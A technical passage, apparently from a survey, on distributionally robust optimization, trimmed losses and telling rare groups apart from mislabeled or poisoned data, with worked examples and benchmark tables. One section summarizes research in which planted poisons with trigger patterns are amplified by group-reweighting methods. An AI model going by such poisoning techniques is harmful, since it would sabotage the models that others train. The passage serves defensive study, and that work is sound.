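Some combinations are redundant. In linear models with the squared loss, adding random noise to the inputs is equivalent to penalizing large parameters, and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, gives the same model as ERM. Using both only strengthens the penalty, by a factor of 1.5 if the blending proportions are uniform. Hanselle and colleagues show that Mixup can change the model with the cross-entropy loss, so these equivalences do not carry over to most classifiers.

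They then tuned single methods and combinations with equal search budgets, on the damaged CIFAR-10 images and on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For the preference data, they trained on comparisons about helpfulness and tested on comparisons about harmlessness. The table gives test error in percent.

| Test data | Data used for choosing | Best single method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
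| Damaged images | ordinary images | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| Damaged images | other kinds of damage | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Damaged images | the same kinds of damage | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Preferences | helpfulness comparisons | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| Preferences | harmlessness comparisons | 38.6 | 32.1 |

Combining methods helped in every row, but the choice of validation data mattered far more. For the images, Wasserstein DRO with its strength tuned on ordinary images had an error of 19.5%. Using ordinary images to select the method as well as its strength gave 24.4%, because they were not enough to identify Wasserstein DRO as the best choice. On the preference data, adding noise to the inputs gave 38.8% with the same kind of tuning, while selecting the method too gave 48.0%, barely better than guessing between two replies.

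KL weighting of individual examples was among the weakest single methods in both tests, with 49.2% on the preference data against 49.0% for ERM. Wasserstein DRO, which perturbs the inputs instead of reweighting examples, was the best single method on the images. However, the image test used damaged photographs, and reweighting cannot reproduce that kind of change to the inputs.

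## Telling a rare group from bad data

Trimming makes sense if the high-loss examples are mostly bad data, and plain DRO makes sense if they are mostly valid examples that the model fits poorly. Hashimoto and colleagues pointed out this conflict in their 2018 paper on DRO for unlabeled groups. They noted that an attacker can easily create a high-loss group that resembles a minority, and left open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues presented DORO as such an algorithm, but it works only when the bad examples have higher losses than the rare ones.

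### The same losses with the roles swapped

In the earlier set of 100 examples, 90 were easy, with loss 0.1, five came from a rare group, with loss 1.5, and five had wrong labels, with loss 4. If the rare group instead has loss 4 and the mislabeled examples have loss 1.5, the list of losses is the same, so DORO trims and weights it the same way. Trimming 5% now removes the entire rare group. CVaR at α = 0.1 then gives the mislabeled examples 5/9.5 of the weight, or about 53%, and they contribute about 90% of the total gradient magnitude with respect to the model's scores. The trimmed CVaR is 0.84 in both cases, so the training loss can't be used to tell them apart.

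The swap is realistic. A loss of 4 means the model gives the correct label a probability of 1.8%, which can easily happen when a network that relies on the background classifies a waterbird on land. A loss of 1.5 means a probability of 22%, which is plausible for a wrong label that the network has partly memorized.

More generally, suppose the rare group makes up a share p of the training data and has the highest losses. If ε is at least p, trimming removes the whole group and the objective no longer depends on it. But to be sure of removing the bad examples, ε must be at least their share. Trimming can therefore remove all the bad examples and keep part of the group only if bad examples are rarer than members of the group. Even then, CVaR can give the remaining members at most (p − ε)/(α(1 − ε)) of the weight, which is 21% for p = 5%, ε = 3% and α = 0.1.

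The benchmark datasets come close to this limit. In the CelebA training set, 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men, or 0.85%. Chi-square DORO did best at ε = 0.01, enough to delete all of them, and CVaR-DORO did best at ε = 0.005, enough to delete 59%. On CivilComments, the smallest group has 1,003 of 269,038 comments, or 0.37%, and DORO dropped one comment from every batch of 128, or 0.78%. Worst-group accuracy still improved on both datasets, so trimming probably did not remove these groups entirely. Counting the trimmed examples from each group would show how much of it was removed.

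### Two explanations for one dataset

Zhai and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this problem completely. Suppose there are only two models to choose from. Model A has zero loss on 99% of the training data and a loss of 10 on the remaining 1%. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. Two explanations fit the data:

- The 1% is a genuine part of the population. At α = 0.1, the clean CVaR is 10 × 0.01/0.1 = 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is better.
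- The 1% is contamination. The clean CVaR is then 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is better.

The training data are identical in both cases, so a learner that picks either model is wrong by 0.5 under one of the explanations.

Assumptions about the losses limit the damage from bad examples without identifying them. The example assumes that the average squared loss on clean data is at most 1, so 1% of the clean data cannot have a loss above 10. If 1% of the data had a loss of 1,000, the learner could conclude that those examples were contaminated. The assumption does not help with the swapped example, because it allows a rare group of 5% to have a loss of up to about 4.5.

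### What the loss leaves out

The bird photographs show what other information could help. We can describe each photograph by two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The label is +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". In this example, the model has learned only the background, and its score is 4 times the background number. Each photograph pushes the model's two weights in the direction of its label times its two numbers.

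| Training photograph | Label | Loss | Push on bird weight | Push on background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | waterbird | 4.02 | up | down |
| Landbird on land | waterbird (wrong) | 4.02 | down | down |
| Landbird on land | landbird | 0.02 | up | up |
| Waterbird on land | landbird (wrong) | 0.02 | down | up |

The two high-loss photographs have the same background and the same label, so they have the same loss, and no threshold on the loss can separate them. The two low-loss photographs also have equal losses, and trimming would keep the mislabeled waterbird, which strengthens the model's reliance on the background. But training pushes the bird weight up on both correctly labeled photographs and down on both mislabeled ones. Anyone who knows that the bird should determine the label can therefore tell the correct labels from the wrong ones.

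Knowing that an example is unusual is not enough to tell whether it belongs to a rare group or is bad data. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by adding poisons, which are training examples that an attacker plants to make a model misbehave, to the bird and celebrity data. It tests two methods that look for rare groups without group labels. JTT trains a first model and gives extra weight to every example it misclassifies. GEORGE clusters the network's internal features and treats the smallest cluster as a rare group. The table shows the share of each kind of example that the methods selected for extra weight, averaged over three runs.

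| Method and data | Poisons | Poisons selected | Rarest group selected | Common groups selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, birds | wrong label plus a trigger pattern | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| JTT, birds | wrong labels aimed at one group | 98.2% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| JTT, birds | slightly altered images, right labels | 100.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% |
| JTT, celebrities | wrong label plus a trigger pattern | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
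| GEORGE, birds | wrong label plus a trigger pattern | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

Both methods found the rare group, but they found the poisoned examples at least as reliably. In one case, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. The GEORGE result shows that using features instead of losses does not solve the problem by itself.

The reverse also happened when EPIc, a defense that deletes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, removed minority examples along with the poisons. In one test, worst-group accuracy was 41%, compared with 55% when the minority examples stayed in. Running a defense and a group method together also failed, because a strict filter left too few minority examples to give extra weight to and a lenient one left poisons for the group method to amplify.

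The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, loss-based methods cannot distinguish minority examples from poisons. The attacker they consider knows which groups are easiest to learn and uses this to design the poisons, so accidental label errors may be easier to detect.

### Evidence from the course of training

Some methods track how predictions change during training instead of relying on a single loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a mislabeled image of a mole with a hard but correctly labeled one. Entropy, which measures how undecided the model is, could not reliably separate such cases. Comparing predictions with labels over the course of training was more informative, because predictions for hard, correctly labeled images matched the labels at some points and not at others, while predictions for mislabeled images mostly stayed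 mismatched.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) checks whether the model's confidence in an example's given label rises faster during training than its confidence in every other class, which typically happens only when the label is correct. Selecting examples by loss alone is less reliable, because a low threshold discards many hard but correct examples and a high one admits many wrong labels. Adding the confidence check to existing methods for noisy labels improved their results on several benchmarks.

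*LiLAW* (2025), which learns weights for easy and hard examples, shows that an example can easily seem hard because its label is wrong. In a noisy version of CIFAR-100, all 25 images with the largest "hard" weights were mislabeled, and the network predicted the true class for every one.

These signals are most useful when the network learns the right features. If it relies on the background, its prediction for a correctly labeled waterbird on land can also disagree with the label for most of training. The examples in these studies were mostly hard to recognize, while members of a neglected group may be easy to recognize with features that the network has not learned.

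*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) ranked examples by how trustworthy their labels seemed and removed the least trusted first. Uncalibrated detectors removed minority-class examples faster than others. Calibrating the detector's underlying model, so that its confidence better matches how often it is right, largely eliminated this bias. The study used rare classes as a stand-in for rare groups within a class, which are harder to handle because the labels do not identify them.

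### A few trusted examples

A small set of examples with reliable class and group labels can supply the missing information. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to choose weights for a larger set without group labels. An influence function estimates how much the loss on the trusted examples would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The method raises the weights of examples that would reduce this loss and lowers the weights of those that would increase it.

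The four photographs show why this can work. Suppose the trusted set has equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. A small training step on the correctly labeled waterbird on land greatly reduces the average loss on that set. A step on the mislabeled landbird hardly changes that average. A step on the mislabeled waterbird raises it, but only slightly at first because the loss on that photograph is so low.

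In the paper's experiments, most correctly labeled minority examples received higher weights than majority examples, and almost all mislabeled minority examples received weights close to zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the larger set were wrong. The paper assumes the trusted labels are reliable, so it recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the trusted set.

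Jo and colleagues compare each example's features with a reference for its class, and this comparison reduces the weight of both mislabeled examples and those that follow the background too closely. They tested random label noise and also wrong labels confined to minority groups, such as waterbirds on land and blond men. The second test is hard because these wrong labels often agree with the shortcut and so have low losses.

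Another option is to correct the labels before giving rare groups more weight. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) corrects them using the labels of nearby examples in feature space. If 30% of labels are wrong at random and an example's 11 nearest neighbors all belong to its true class, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if a waterbird on land has mostly landbirds on land as neighbors, the vote replaces its correct label with a wrong one.

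### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

A group can have a high loss because its data are poor, even if the model handles it as well as possible. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of images from bad cameras. Plain group DRO would then optimize mainly for those images, making small gains there at the cost of much worse results elsewhere. They suggest subtracting a constant from each group's loss:

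minimize over θ the maximum over groups s of (Rₛ(θ) − cₛ)

Here Rₛ is the average loss of group s. A natural choice for cₛ is the lowest loss the same type of model can reach when trained for that group alone.

Suppose group 1 has clear images and group 2 has labels that are wrong 30% of the time. The lowest loss a model can reach is 0.10 on group 1 and 0.61 on group 2.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest loss after subtraction |
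|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Plain group DRO selects B, which is 0.03 better than A on the noisy group and 0.40 worse on the other. With the constants subtracted, A is much better.

Słowik and Bottou call these constants calibration coefficients, where "calibration" has a different meaning than it does for losses or probabilities. In one sense, choosing them is equivalent to choosing group weights. If θ* is a local minimum of any weighted average of the group losses, setting each cₛ to the group's loss at θ* makes θ* a local minimum of the calibrated problem. Every group's loss minus its cₛ is then zero at θ*, so a nearby model with a lower maximum would have a lower loss on every group. Its weighted average would also be lower, which is impossible because θ* is a local minimum of that average.

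By choosing the constants, the user therefore decides which differences between groups to accept. A group's lowest reachable loss may be high because someone collected too little data about it or chose unsuitable features, and subtracting that loss would mean accepting the failure. Słowik and Bottou advise first checking whether the results for each group in isolation are acceptable, and improving the data or the model if not. They also recommend a trial deployment, examining the system's worst errors to find groups that the designers missed.

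This approach requires known groups. A flexible model can reach a loss near zero on a single example whether its label is right or wrong, so subtracting the lowest achievable loss would change almost nothing.

### Regret instead of loss

Regret is the difference between a model's loss and the lowest loss any available model could achieve on the same distribution. If each group's constant is its lowest achievable loss, training minimizes the worst-case regret over the groups. The worst case can also be taken over every distribution in an uncertainty set.

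Minimizing the worst-case regret instead of the worst-case loss can prevent the collapse described earlier, in which robust training drives every score to zero. Suppose all examples have the same input, 90% have the label +1, and α = 0.2. The CVaR adversary can make the two labels equally common, so the robust model gives each a probability of 50%. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives +1 a probability of 80%. The balanced case counts for less under regret because even the best model has a high loss on it. The benefit shrinks when there are many distinct inputs, because the adversary can give all the weight at some inputs to the wrong label. A flexible model could fit that label perfectly, so the regret there equals the full loss.

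*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies regret to language model training. Developers often train these models against a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Too much of this training can raise the predicted rating while the true quality falls. The paper's uncertainty set contains alternative rewards rather than reweighted examples.

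Suppose two responses have predicted rewards of 1 and 0, and an adversary can change the rewards by a total of 2. To maximize the worst-case reward, the model should choose each response half the time, which ignores the predicted ranking. To minimize the worst-case regret, it should choose the response with the higher predicted reward 75% of the time. As the total allowed change grows, this share falls toward one half.

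In their experiments, the regret method peaked at 1.43 on a held-out "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. Two standard training methods, GRPO and PPO, peaked at 1.27 and 1.20, and ordinary DRO peaked at 0.79. Because these are peak values during training, a developer would need a similar measure of quality to know when to stop. The comparison supports using regret to reduce excessive pessimism, but it does not test whether regret can distinguish rare examples from mislabeled ones.

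### Choosing ε and α

Zhai and colleagues tried several values of ε on CelebA with α fixed at 0.2. Worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005, so they conjecture that about 0.5% of the data is noise. However, the same peak would appear if larger values of ε began to remove blond men, who make up 0.85% of the data, so it doesn't establish how many examples were bad.

The choice of α is also indirect. In theory, α should equal the share of the smallest group, about 0.0085 on CelebA. With ε = 0.01, both DORO versions did best at α = 0.25, about thirty times as large. A larger α limits the weight that surviving outliers can receive. If they made up 0.5% of the data, their maximum share of the weight under CVaR would fall from 59% at α = 0.0085 to 2% at α = 0.25. But CVaR at α = 0.25 gives no specific guarantee for groups smaller than a quarter of the data.

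### Choosing a model without group labels

In an appendix, Zhai and colleagues tested three rules for choosing a model when the validation data has no group labels: highest average accuracy, lowest CVaR and lowest CVaR-DORO risk. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy (%) on CelebA for each rule. The DRO and DORO methods used α = 0.2, and DORO also used ε = 0.005.

| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO risk |
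|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

When models were selected without group labels, CVaR-DORO lost its entire advantage, and ordinary training (ERM) had the highest worst-group accuracy under every selection rule. The saved epochs included good DORO models, but none of the rules selected them.

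Zhai and colleagues use the zero-one theorem to argue that no rule for choosing a model can be provably better than picking the one with the highest average accuracy, unless the rule makes assumptions about the groups. Suppose a rule picks a model with a higher error rate than another. If a group contains as many of the chosen model's mistakes as its size allows, the other model's error on any group of that size is no higher. This group is constructed artificially, so the argument shows that no such rule can be guaranteed to do better for all groups, but one could still work for real groups.

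*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) proposes limiting the possible groups by using a generative model as the adversary. The model learns to produce labelled text and gives more weight to kinds of text on which the classifier does badly. Because its weights come from patterns in the text, it should have more difficulty singling out isolated wrong labels than an adversary that weights each example freely, but it could still give more weight to systematic errors.

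Their Minmax rule saves the classifier and the adversary at regular points during training:

1. Discard any adversary whose KL divergence from the validation data is estimated to exceed ln 10, the divergence needed to put all the weight on a group of one tenth.
2. Compute each classifier's validation loss under every remaining adversary, including those from other points in training.
3. Choose the classifier whose highest loss is the lowest.

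If one classifier has losses of 0.3 and 0.9 under two adversaries and another has 0.5 and 0.6, the rule chooses the second because its worst loss is lower. Greedy-Minmax, a version that uses fewer resources, keeps only the best classifier so far. The same comparison can be used to choose settings such as the temperature. Zhai and colleagues point out that both rules still performed much worse than selection with group labels. Wrong labels in the validation data could also lead to worse choices, since a classifier that predicts the true label has a higher loss on those examples.

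Later work still relies on group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which also allows for shifts within groups, chooses its settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. It also tests on a version of the bird data with corrected labels, so even this benchmark for rare groups originally contained wrong labels. Someone who has group labels for validation can also use them to set the training weights, as the influence-function method does.
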